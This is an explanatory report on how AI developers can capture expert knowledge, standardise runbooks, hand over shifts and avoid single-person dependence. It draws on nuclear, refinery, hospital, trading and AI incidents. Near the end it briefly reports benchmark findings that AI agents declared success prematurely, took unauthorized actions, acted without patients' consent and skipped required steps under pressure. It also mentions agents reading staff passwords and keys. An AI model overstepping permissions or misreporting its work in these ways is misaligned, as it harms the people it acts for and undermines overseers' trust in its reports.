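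However, the employees in these simulations were also language models, and the researchers had given them the facts in words. The agent never had to help anyone express something they could do but not explain. Zuin and colleagues tested a way to find knowledge that is scattered around a company, which Collins would call relational. Finding such knowledge is still worth automating, since OpenAI's incident leaders lacked it in July 2026.

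Other researchers have used interviews in which a client explains what a new piece of software should do. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested a chatbot based on GPT-4o in 33 simulated interviews. The chatbot drew out up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many mistakes as human interviewers do. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the best of seven models uncovered only 32% of the requirements, and none scored much above zero on preferences about visual style.

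The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Korn and colleagues counted all requirements, including those that a client would mention without much prompting. Jin and colleagues counted only what the client had left out of the first description, which is closer to the problem of tacit knowledge. Their client was simulated by GPT-5.1, but in a comparison it revealed information much as real users did (agreement of 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The poor results on style are a bad sign for cases like the long-winded answers, which are partly a matter of taste. Newer models may well do better.

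In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) tested an AI interviewer on 66 software professionals and students in Brazil. A customised version of ChatGPT interviewed each of them about their work for 10 to 15 minutes. About 91% rated the experience positively, but 29% found the questions generic and 27% wanted more depth. More people leaned towards a human interviewer (38%) than towards the AI (20%).

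These figures show that people will tolerate an AI interviewer, at least for a quarter of an hour. They don't measure how much information it gets from them, because Gheyi and colleagues collected the AI's summaries rather than the full conversations, had no human interviewers for comparison, and heard only from people who finished. The complaints about depth matter most here because the critical decision method depends on good follow-up questions. An interviewer that accepts "I just had a feeling" and moves on will miss the knowledge it was meant to find.

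In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o instead of interviews to work out how expert tutors decide what to say. They gave it 320 conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They compared GPT-4o's advice with a three-step guide that other researchers had based on interviews with four expert tutors. Then 456 people with no experience of teaching mathematics replied to children's mistakes, with one of several kinds of guidance or none.

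On a scale of 0 to 10, novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the guide from the interviews they scored 0.43 below, and with the advice GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations they scored 0.09 above, which is effectively level. So GPT-4o picked up something that the interviews had missed, or at least that the guide did not convey.

However, the gain was mainly in warmth. Novices with the model's advice wrote more caring replies than those with the interview guide, but not significantly more useful ones. GPT-4o also scored the replies in the main analysis. Its advice told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, and it may have scored replies that did this more highly, although Cho and colleagues got consistent results with other models. The comparison also put the interviews at a disadvantage, because their guide offered ten strategies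 and ten intentions to choose from, with encouragement listed among them. A shorter guide based on the same interviews might have closed much of the gap.

An AI developer could try this approach on common alerts, for which it has hundreds of records of what novices and experts did. It would need to record more than the commands they typed, because a log doesn't show which graph persuaded an engineer to roll back. For a rare emergency there may be only one or two past cases, too few for a model to find much of a pattern, so someone still has to ask the engineer who was on duty what they saw.

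## Do runbooks make shifts behave alike?

A developer that has captured a useful habit from its best engineer will want every shift to adopt it. Shift variation means that different teams respond differently to the same situation. A shared runbook should reduce it because every team reads the same steps, but experiments with nuclear crews suggest that teams can still differ a great deal, especially when the steps don't fit the event. The incoming shift also can't learn from a runbook what the outgoing shift has seen and suspected.

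### Measuring the difference

Some shifts usually respond faster than others, and each shift's response times also vary from day to day. An analyst can split the variance in response times (the average squared distance from the mean) into a between-shift part and a within-shift part. The between-shift share shows how much response times depend on who is on duty.

In this invented example, four shifts handle the same kind of fault equally often, both before and after the company introduces a runbook. Within each shift, handling times have a variance of 100, so they typically differ from the shift's average by about 10 minutes.

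| Shift | Average before (minutes) | Squared distance from 40 | Average after (minutes) | Squared distance from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 400 | 28 | 16 |
| B | 30 | 100 | 30 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 900 | 38 | 36 |
| **Mean** | **40** | **350** | **32** | **14** |

Before the runbook, the between-shift variance is 350, and shift membership explains 350 / (350 + 100), or 78%, of the total. Afterwards, the between-shift variance is 14, and shift membership explains 14 / (14 + 100), or 12%. Most of the improvement comes from shift D. Shift A gets slower, perhaps because the runbook added a check that A used to skip, or because its author didn't know about A's quicker method.

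A real team would need many incidents to trust such figures. If each shift had handled only five, luck alone would produce a between-shift variance of about 15, even if the shifts were identical. The example's variance of 14 would then be no evidence of a remaining difference, though 350 would still be hard to explain by luck.

The percentage can also rise when the shifts' averages are no further apart. If the within-shift variance fell to 10 while the between-shift variance stayed at 14, the between-shift share would rise to 58%. A report should therefore give the averages in minutes too.

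Night shifts may also get different faults and have fewer colleagues to ask, so a slow night shift isn't necessarily a less capable one. Running the same drill with every shift makes the comparison fairer. The analyst should record what each shift did, because two shifts can both take 30 minutes even if one restores the old system prompt and the other adds a risky line to it.

### Fourteen crews with the same procedures

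*The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, casts doubt on the assumption that detailed emergency procedures keep nuclear plant crews' behavior within narrow limits. Specialists in human reliability analysis (HRA), who estimate the risk of human error, have often made this assumption. In the study, fourteen licensed crews from one plant went through emergencies in a simulator at Halden, Norway. They used the same procedures and didn't know beforehand what would go wrong.

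The emergencies involved the steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. In one, a tube burst and let radioactive water into the steam system, so the crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator. In the other, the generators lost their water supply. If the crew couldn't restore it, they had to cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", pumping water in and releasing it through relief valves. Each emergency had an easier and a harder version.

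| Task | Limit | Crews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the damaged generator, easier version | 20 minutes | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the damaged generator, harder version | 25 minutes | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed, easier version | Before the generators ran dry | 0 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed, harder version | Before the generators ran dry | 7 of 10 |
| Notice a leaking relief valve | 5 minutes | 7 of 7 |

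In the harder version of the burst-tube scenario, a steam pipe also broke, and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak were missing. Most crews reached the right procedure by working out what had happened from other readings, mainly the rising water level in one generator, rather than by following the written conditions for switching procedures. All 14 crews eventually isolated that generator, but half took too long.

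In the harder version of the lost-water-supply scenario, two of the three level gauges were wrong. Under the procedure, crews had to start bleed and feed once the water level in two generators fell below 12%, which the faulty gauges would never show. The seven late crews started 4 to 24 minutes after the generators ran dry, but before the simulated reactor core was damaged. One crew's operators suspected the gauges, but their supervisor disagreed. Two other crews had the trends on their screens but didn't question them because they were too absorbed in the procedure's instructions for restoring the water supply.

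The study gives two explanations for the differences. Small early choices made the crews diverge, because a crew that read faster or took another branch of the procedure soon faced a different situation in the plant. The crews also differed in how they divided tasks, shared information and made decisions. In the scenario with the faulty gauges, differences in experience did not explain which crews did well.

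An earlier NRC report describes some of these working habits. The shift supervisors had the same initial training, but some were more democratic and others more autocratic, and they differed in when and how often they called meetings. Crews read the procedures aloud at slightly different speeds. All the crews had learned to repeat an order back in full, but some people found this too formal and answered "OK".

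These results can't show how much the procedures reduced variation, because every crew had them. Crews did better in the easier versions, where the procedures fitted, but they might have done so without procedures. The researchers also designed the harder versions to make performance vary, and the crews worked with one operator fewer than usual. Each crew ran each version only once, so a slow result could mean a slow crew or a bad day, and nobody can calculate the equivalent of the 78% in the invented example.

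An AI developer would have the same problem, because it would have few incidents and hardly any two would be alike. In *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators*, Massaiu (2014) combined results from 23 crews at four plants in two countries to try to get more out of scarce data. One of his measures put different tasks on a common scale, based on how close each crew came to failing. A developer could record how much of the allowed time each shift had left, and compare shifts across several kinds of fault. Massaiu also warns that a count of departures from a written step may become useless once somebody changes the step, which would happen often at an AI company.

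### What the last shift knew

Both shifts can learn from a runbook how to start a system, but the incoming shift also needs to know how far the outgoing one got. A failure to pass this on contributed to the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on March 23, 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes the handover in detail in its official inquiry.

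During the night, an operator began filling a tower 170 feet high with flammable liquid. The startup procedure called for a gauge reading of 50%, but he filled the tower until the gauge read 99%, a common practice at the refinery. He then stopped the startup so that the day shift could finish it. The procedure covered only a startup without a break, and he had neither used it nor marked which steps he had completed. He left about an hour early, after a brief conversation with his supervisor and the night control-room operator. According to CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the logbook entry read: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." (ISOM was the processing unit, "raff" the liquid, and "pack" meant fill.)

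The night control-room operator had not filled the tower himself, so he could tell his replacement little more than what was in the entry. The replacement took the entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. An experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift about the startup. Because the storage tanks seemed full, managers at a morning meeting understood that the startup would not go ahead, but nobody told the crew.

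The day shift then pumped in more liquid for over three hours while the valve that should have let it out stayed closed. The gauge could measure only the bottom nine feet of the tower. It showed about eight feet, and falling, when the liquid had reached 158 feet. The tower overflowed, and the escaping vapour exploded.

A better handover might not have prevented the accident. The gauge was wrong, a second alarm had failed without anyone noticing, and the operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. But the day shift would have been more likely to question the gauge if it had known what the night shift had done. BP had no rule on what operators had to tell each other at shift change.

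Hospitals have tested such a rule. Starmer, Spector and colleagues, in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), studied nine hospitals where junior doctors began handing over patients in a standard format called I-PASS. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the practice going. Across 10,740 admissions before and after the change, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Injuries that better care could have prevented fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, a drop of 30%. Handovers took no longer than before.

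AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, calls I-PASS the "gold standard" for handovers. The Hospitalist (2015) cautions that a before-and-after study can't prove the programme caused the improvement. The caution is justified, although unpreventable injuries hardly changed, which makes a general improvement in patients' health a less likely explanation. Critical Care Alert's *Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors* (2015) notes that most earlier studies of handovers took place at a single centre, so a study of nine hospitals is an advance. Even so, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine, so a shared format evidently didn't make the hospitals alike either.

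The format would suit an AI service fairly well. The left column below uses the five headings listed in MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*, and the notes on the right are invented.

| I-PASS heading | Note at the end of an evening shift |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Needs watching; few users affected so far |
| Patient summary | New system prompt at 18:00. German answers have looked too short since about 20:00 |
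| Action list | Read 20 more German answers at 02:00 |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | I suspect the safety filter, not the prompt, but haven't tested this. If complaints double, restore the old filter and call the model owner |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night engineer repeats the plan and asks which filter version was running before |

The outgoing engineer can use the fourth heading to record a suspicion that isn't strong enough for an incident ticket. Without that heading, the night engineer would probably see a short answer in German, find no alert and move on. The last heading lets the engineers discover a misunderstanding while both are still there. The headings don't help if the outgoing engineer hasn't noticed anything or is too embarrassed to write down a guess. They might have helped at OpenAI in 2026, where what one team had seen did not reach another.

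### Two months of notes from Meta

Meta has published a rare record of engineers working in rotation on a large training run. The company trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on about 1,000 processors from November 5, 2021, to January 6, 2022. The engineers on duty kept a 114-page logbook.

Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates from the speed of the processors that the training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. The loss, a measure of the model's errors, sometimes rose suddenly, and the engineers found they could recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

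Notes can pass on a remedy like this quite well, because the next engineer can see what a colleague tried and whether it worked. Like other logs, they help less in deciding whether a new rise in the loss is serious enough to need the same remedy, or which checkpoint to go back to.

Readers of a long log also have to work out the current situation for themselves. Lockwood noticed that the logbook's dates span 63 days, whereas Susan Zhang, one of the model's developers, had spoken of 56 days of training. He had not searched the logbook for the reason for the difference. An engineer returning from a week off would have had about 13 pages to catch up on, possibly with a failed job waiting. A short summary at the top, rewritten at every handover, would have saved them some time.

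The logbook is several years old, and engineers who train today's models have better tools for detecting failures. It is still useful as a record of what people thought before they knew how the run would end. Hugging Face's 2025 training playbook has clearer explanations, but its writers already knew which of their guesses had been right.

### When every shift makes the same mistake

Making shifts behave alike helps only if they all do the right thing. In one of the Halden scenarios, a relief valve kept leaking after the crew closed it. All seven crews failed to detect the leak within the five-minute limit, because the next steps of the procedure led them to other work and the pressure readings at that point didn't look alarming. Their outcomes didn't vary, so anyone measuring only variation would have rated the procedure perfect. The test was harsh, though, since clearer signs of the leak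 appeared only after the five minutes were up.

Shifts can also behave alike because they share a habit that contradicts the written procedure. Most of the 19 startups at Texas City in the five years before the explosion departed from the procedure, many in the same way, by heating the tower too far or too fast. A manager who noticed the similarity would have been wrong to conclude that the operators were following the procedure.

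Shared mistakes are especially harmful when a fault lasts through several shifts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four shifts has a 10% chance of misjudging a fault. All four will misjudge one fault in 10,000 if they judge independently, but one in ten if they all follow a runbook that is wrong for 10% of faults. The average number of mistakes is the same, but in the second case a new shift never corrects the previous shift's mistake. Real shifts fall somewhere in between, because they share training and read one another's notes.

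On the other hand, a mistake in a shared runbook is easier to correct once somebody has found it. The owner changes one entry, and every shift that follows the runbook changes with it. If each shift had its own private method, somebody would have to find out what each method was and correct it separately. Developers also have good reason to want uniform answers to some questions, such as when to stop a run and whom to call, because how long a dangerous agent keeps running shouldn't depend on which shift is on duty.

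Any remaining differences between shifts can show the owner what to fix. If three shifts restore the old version and the fourth restarts the servers, the entry may be ambiguous, or the fourth shift may know something that the others don't. The owner has to find out which before copying the shift with the best result. Of the three Halden crews that started bleed and feed in time despite the faulty gauges, two succeeded more or less by accident. One had started a safety system that the plant didn't yet need, and the other had failed to lower the pressure in the steam generators as instructed. Both errors raised the reactor's pressure, which happened to meet a different written condition for starting bleed and feed.

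In the third crew, an operator noticed that the level readings made no sense and persuaded the supervisor to act. That crew was slow in other ways and the expert observer rated it low, but the operator's observation was worth adding to the procedure. With one extra line, the procedure could have every crew compare the trends of all three gauges and distrust any gauge whose reading stops falling while its generator is still losing water.

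## Does documentation end dependence on one person?

In the Halden simulator, one crew started cooling the reactor in time because an operator noticed that the gauges made no sense. A team that relies on such a person has a single-person dependence if an operation fails or stalls when that person is away. A runbook can pass on some of what the person knows, but a colleague who knows what to do may still lack the password or the authority to give the order.

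### Knowledge, access and authority

To withdraw a model at 2 a.m., a company needs someone who knows which servers run it, someone whose account can stop those servers, and someone with the authority to order the withdrawal. In a small team, one senior engineer may fill all three roles.

If the engineer a company depends on is on a plane, a colleague can use a good runbook to find out where the servers are, how to request access and who decides. But the colleague can't log in until the company has set up an account with the right permissions, and can't properly give the order unless managers have agreed to it beforehand. A runbook therefore addresses only the company's dependence on what the engineer knows. In a December 2024 outage, for example, OpenAI's engineers knew the cause but couldn't reach the systems they needed to fix it.

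### Counting the people a project can't lose

Programmers measure this risk by a project's truck factor, the smallest number of people whose sudden loss, whether in a truck accident or to another employer, would put the project in serious difficulty. The worry predates the measure. In 1994, a member of the mailing list for the programming language Python posted an invented death notice for its creator, Guido van Rossum, after a meeting at which the main objection to using Python was its dependence on him.

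Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their program reads the history of each file and scores every developer who changed it:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × *C* + 0.164 × *D* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *A*)

*C* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not, *D* is the number of changes the developer made to it, and *A* is the number that other people made. Creating a file adds as much to the score as nearly seven later changes (1.098 / 0.164). A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is high enough and close enough to the highest score for that file. The program then removes the developer with the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. If Ana is the only author of six files out of ten, Ben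 of three and Carla of one, removing Ana leaves four files with an author, so the truck factor is one.

The truck factor was one in 34% of the projects and two in another 31%. The highest was 57, for the core of the Linux operating system.

When Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether their project would be in trouble without the people the program had identified, those from 30 projects agreed at least partly and those from 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought somebody else could take over. Two projects had lost their only main author and survived. In one, some problems went unsolved for a long time before another developer offered to maintain it. A developer of the other credited its thorough documentation and the people ready to teach newcomers the rules. When developers named what softens such a loss, documentation was the most common answer with 36 mentions, followed by an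 active community with 15. These answers are the opinions of people who know the projects well, not measured effects.

The truck factor is a poor proxy for operating skill. An on-call engineer may have handled every outage for two years without writing a single file, and the author of the rollback script may never have had to use it at night. The count also depends heavily on which files are included. For Homebrew, a program that installs other software, it falls from 250 to 2 if thousands of small installation recipes are left out. AI-written code could distort the estimates further, because an engineer who accepts a file from a language model may get credit as its author without understanding it well. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) investigates this problem.

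An AI developer could use a simpler count. For each emergency procedure, it would list the people who have carried it out without help in the past six months, the people whose accounts have the access it requires, and the people authorized to order it. It would then start by adding people to the shortest list.

### How much cover do three people give?

Suppose, using an invented figure, that staff can reach each qualified person 70% of the time. With three such people, the chance that all are unreachable is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so staff can reach at least one of them 97.3% of the time.

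The chance of reaching everyone needed is lower when the job requires several kinds of people. If three people know how to withdraw the model, two others have the access and one executive has the authority, the chance of reaching at least one person from each group is 0.973 × 0.91 × 0.70, or about 62%. A perfect runbook would let anyone on duty do the part that needs knowledge, but it would raise the chance only to 64%. Giving the executive two deputies instead would raise it to 86%.

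All these figures hold only if absences are independent, and often they aren't. Colleagues in one time zone sleep at the same hours, take the same public holidays and go to the same conferences. In a large incident, they may all be busy with another part of it. An outage can take down the paging system that was supposed to wake them. A government can also remove many people at once. The US order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, so a team of foreign engineers would have lost its access.

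Even occasional shared absences can leave many more nights without cover. Suppose that nobody can be reached on 5% of nights, and that each person is still reachable 70% of the time overall. With three people, the share of nights without anyone reachable then rises from 2.7% to about 6.7%. Hiring more people can't bring that share below 5%. Moving one of the three to another continent might, if that person also has a separate way of receiving alerts.

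### The eighth server at Knight Capital

An operation can also depend on one person not making a mistake. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software release that one technician had left incomplete. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

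Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on.

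The technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for releasing code.

From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

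Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up. But their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits or raise an automatic alarm, so they had to know the limits from memory to realise that the firm had passed them.

Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

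They had, in effect, rolled back the release. A runbook with only the instruction "restore the previous version" would have led them to do the same thing. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the orders whatever the cause.

The SEC also argued that a written double-check could have caught the missed server. It probably could have, though a second technician might have signed without looking, as some surgical teams do with their checklists. A script that compares the code on all eight servers would be more reliable. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in an earlier failure, in October 2011, when it left test data in use after a weekend drill. It responded partly by adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could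 send wrong orders for other reasons.

### One person with too much power

At xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, the danger was that one person could change the system prompt Grok used on the social network X. Somebody did so at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, and Grok began to give answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the company did not disclose who was responsible.

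xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. In a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), it said that the process "was circumvented in this incident". So the company did have a rule, but its software let someone get around it.

IT-Online lists the controls that xAI announced afterwards:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on a change.
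- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

The checks on employees are the most useful of these measures if the software enforces them, because publication and monitoring catch a bad prompt only after users start seeing its effects. Publication also works only if the published text is the one Grok uses.

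There had been a similar case in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources and xAI also blamed an unauthorised change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI attributed the February change to a former OpenAI employee. Two cases in about three months point to weak controls more than to one careless employee. In July 2025, a congressional task force was still asking xAI which checks it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office). xAI may have added some by then, but outsiders evidently couldn't tell.

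A company shouldn't ban staff outright from making changes alone at night. On a Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI's staff edited ChatGPT's prompt to make the model less flattering. If they had needed to wait for a reviewer, users would have had the flattering model for longer.

### What people take with them

People can usually phone a colleague who is on holiday, but they may not be able to reach one who left ten years ago. The US nuclear weapons programme had this problem with Fogbank, a material in the W76 submarine warhead whose composition and purpose are secret. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, describes what happened when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tried to make it again.

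The agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. By 2000, almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant. Managers recognised the danger and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material.

They carried out none of this fully. The new plant opened about a year late, and work in the pilot plant stopped for a time when the money went to other programmes. Managers dropped the substitute because they were confident they could repeat what the agency had done before. In March 2007, they found problems in the final batches. The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, and spent $69 million on the consequences: $22 million on solving the production problems, $23 million on a substitute after all, and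 $24 million on keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to lost knowledge. GAO noted that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warheads. Part of the trouble was also a lack of authority, which a better description of the old process would not have fixed. The W76 programme manager saw that the new plant was late and told headquarters, but had no power over its construction or over a dispute about safety rules.

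The agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it conceded that retirements had complicated the work but said the new material was at least as good as the original. An article from Los Alamos, the laboratory that worked on the warhead, is consistent with both accounts. The article, quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, said that most of the original workers were no longer available and that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. So the records were good enough to start from, but staff still had to relearn the process by experiment.

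The original workers may never have known some of what their successors learned. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* sums up the technical lesson of the Los Alamos article as "It's the impurity, stupid!" If the original workers didn't know that an impurity mattered, an exit interview could not have revealed it, just as some of Collins's laser builders could not have explained why one lead had to be short.

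In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers to argue that the weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

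Fogbank supports the claim about reinvention, since the agency needed years and several failures to make a material it had made before. It also shows why the qualification matters. Losing experts made the work slower and more expensive, but the engineers knew that the material was possible, had some records and could test their product, and they succeeded.

An archive helps only if people can find things in it. Los Alamos National Laboratory has drawn on the papers of Rocky Flats, a closed plant in Colorado, to restart production of plutonium cores for warheads. At first, an employee digitised part of the collection but had to leave most of it behind. Even after the laboratory revived the effort to move the archive in 2019, for some time staff could quickly access only about a quarter of the technical reports electronically.

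AI developers probably lose less when someone leaves. Their weights, code and logs remain, and their services change every few months, so some of what the person knew would soon be obsolete. But they can still lose the reasons behind a setting, or the knowledge that a fix was tried and failed. In the incidents described in earlier sections, OpenAI and Anthropic traced their problems to bugs, poor decisions and messages that didn't get through, and neither company blamed a departure. This is only weak evidence that departures do no harm, since staff may not realise when a colleague's absence has made a diagnosis take three hours instead of one.

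### Comparing the remedies

The comparison in this table rests on reasoning and on the cases above, not on experiments.

| Remedy | What it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-training | Dependence on one person's knowledge | Skills fade without practice |
| Deputies with authority | Dependence on one person's authority | The deputy waits for the boss anyway |
| Two-person approval | Unchecked mistakes and misuse of power | Nobody is available to approve |
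| Logged emergency access | Dependence on one person's access | Somebody steals the credentials, or nobody reads the log |

AWS warns that an emergency plan fails if the only one or two people who can carry it out are unavailable. It recommends regular cross-training and documents that don't assume expertise. Cross-training takes more staff time than writing documents, because it occupies both the expert and the learner, but it can pass on judgement that interviews don't capture. To keep the skill, the learner has to do the job occasionally without the expert's help.

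Naming a deputy is easy, but it isn't enough. A deputy who expects trouble for acting alone will spend an hour trying to reach the boss. The company can prevent this by setting a time limit, such as letting the deputy decide if the boss hasn't answered within ten minutes. It should also promise not to punish reasonable decisions that turn out to be wrong. Under OpenAI's new rule, the people who answer a severe alert can stop a run themselves, so they don't need to find a deputy.

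Two-person approval would have addressed the unchecked release at Knight and the unauthorised prompt at xAI. It also makes absence a bigger problem, because two people have to be available. With three qualified people, each reachable 70% of the time, the chance of reaching at least two is 78.4%, compared with 97.3% for at least one. A company would need six people to raise the chance of reaching two above 97%. Even when both answer, the second needs time to understand the situation, and Knight lost roughly $10 million for every minute the router ran.

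The sensible compromise is to let one person suspend a model or disconnect an agent from the network, but require two to release a new version, restore an old one, lift a safeguard or delete weights. A disgruntled employee could still misuse the power to stop a system, so a second person should have to confirm the suspension within an hour or two. The rule also has to name each action precisely, because removing the new code at Knight looked like a way to stop the problem but spread it.

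Emergency access can cover urgent changes that aren't shutdowns, such as OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit. The person on duty opens a sealed account, the system immediately notifies colleagues and records every command, and someone else reviews the change the next morning. The company has to assign that review to someone, or nobody will act on the notices, just as nobody acted on Knight's 97 emails. It must also keep the credentials where its own agents can't reach them, unlike the passwords and keys that OpenAI's agents read in July 2026.

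A developer can test for all three kinds of dependence at once by running a drill in which the person everyone usually calls has to stay silent. If the others don't know what to do, the developer has to improve the runbook or train them. If they know what to do but can't log in, it has to change their permissions. If they can log in but nobody dares to give the order, it has to appoint a deputy.

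## Can AI systems write and follow the runbooks?

AI agents can answer alerts at any hour and read a long runbook in seconds, so they could help with slow night shifts and reliance on irreplaceable colleagues. Agents already investigate incidents at Microsoft and Anthropic, though people usually decide how to respond. In tests, good instructions from people help agents a great deal, but agents still fail many tasks even when they have the right instructions.

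### From the page to the action

Suppose an alert shows that a chat service is failing. An AI agent can go wrong at every stage of the response: finding the right runbook, turning its text into ordered steps, running commands through its tools, checking that the service has recovered, and calling a person if it gets stuck.

The agent in *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a procedure by comparing the fault with the names of the stored procedures and taking the closest matches, so it may never find a badly named one. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents did substantially worse when they had to decide which instructions to load, and when irrelevant ones were mixed in, even though the right instructions were always available. Some nuclear crews had the same trouble when they could not reach the procedure for their exact accident from the page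 they were on.

The runbook's text is often the next obstacle. In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) checked, line by line, 92 troubleshooting guides that Microsoft's engineers use often. The largest group of faults (37.4%) concerned clarity, mostly actions the guides didn't describe and conditions nobody could measure. Another 27.2% concerned database searches, typically because the guide still contained the fixed times of an old incident. An experienced engineer changes these times without thinking, but an agent may leave them in and search the wrong day.

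Agents also pick the wrong tools. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested two common types of agent on more than 1,800 tasks with written procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods or registering patients. One type completed 27% of the tasks and the other 48%. When the agents had many more tools than a task needed, they chose a wrong one nearly every time. These figures are old, and a later version of the test reports 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus. The researchers also deliberately added distracting detail and redundant tools to imitate messy company documents.

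Agents are also weak at checking their results. On the 20 repair tasks of *Incident-Arena* (2026), they commonly made repairs that didn't last, declared success too early or took unauthorized actions. A rule can require service to stay normal for a while before anyone closes the incident, but it helps only if the agent waits.

An agent can also get the right result by breaking the rules. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents acting on behalf of patients reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921. Most often, they acted without a permission they needed, usually the patient's consent. Among the successful runs, the share with a violation rose from 11% on easy cases to 45% on hard ones. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), agents handling software operations under pressure also skipped steps, such as running a backup script, and compliance was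 often below 20–30%.

People take shortcuts too, as the Dutch squadron did with its paperwork. A company can deal with an agent's shortcuts more directly, by using ordinary software to block step 4 until the agent has completed step 3. Mao and colleagues built much of their system around this idea.

### Can a procedure stand in for experience?

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) compares today's agents to an on-call engineer hired for a single incident, because each agent starts with no memory of earlier faults. A runbook is one way to give the agent knowledge of those faults.

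Pei and colleagues tested an AI agent with and without written procedures. They injected 90 faults of nine kinds into a demonstration online shop and scored how well the agent identified each fault's location and type. The agent, based on GPT-3.5-Turbo, scored 54.1 out of 100 with the procedures and 15.4 without them. It scored only 27.5 when it had the procedures but not the prompts explaining how to use them. The model is several generations old, and the faults came from a short list of familiar kinds, so the test provides little evidence about how agents handle new kinds of fault.

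*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from recent models. It tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 87 tasks in eight fields, with and without "skills" written by people. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and examples. The average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved. With skills, a weaker model, MiniMax M3, completed 53.0% of the tasks, slightly more than the 51.5% that GPT-5.5 completed without them in the same software.

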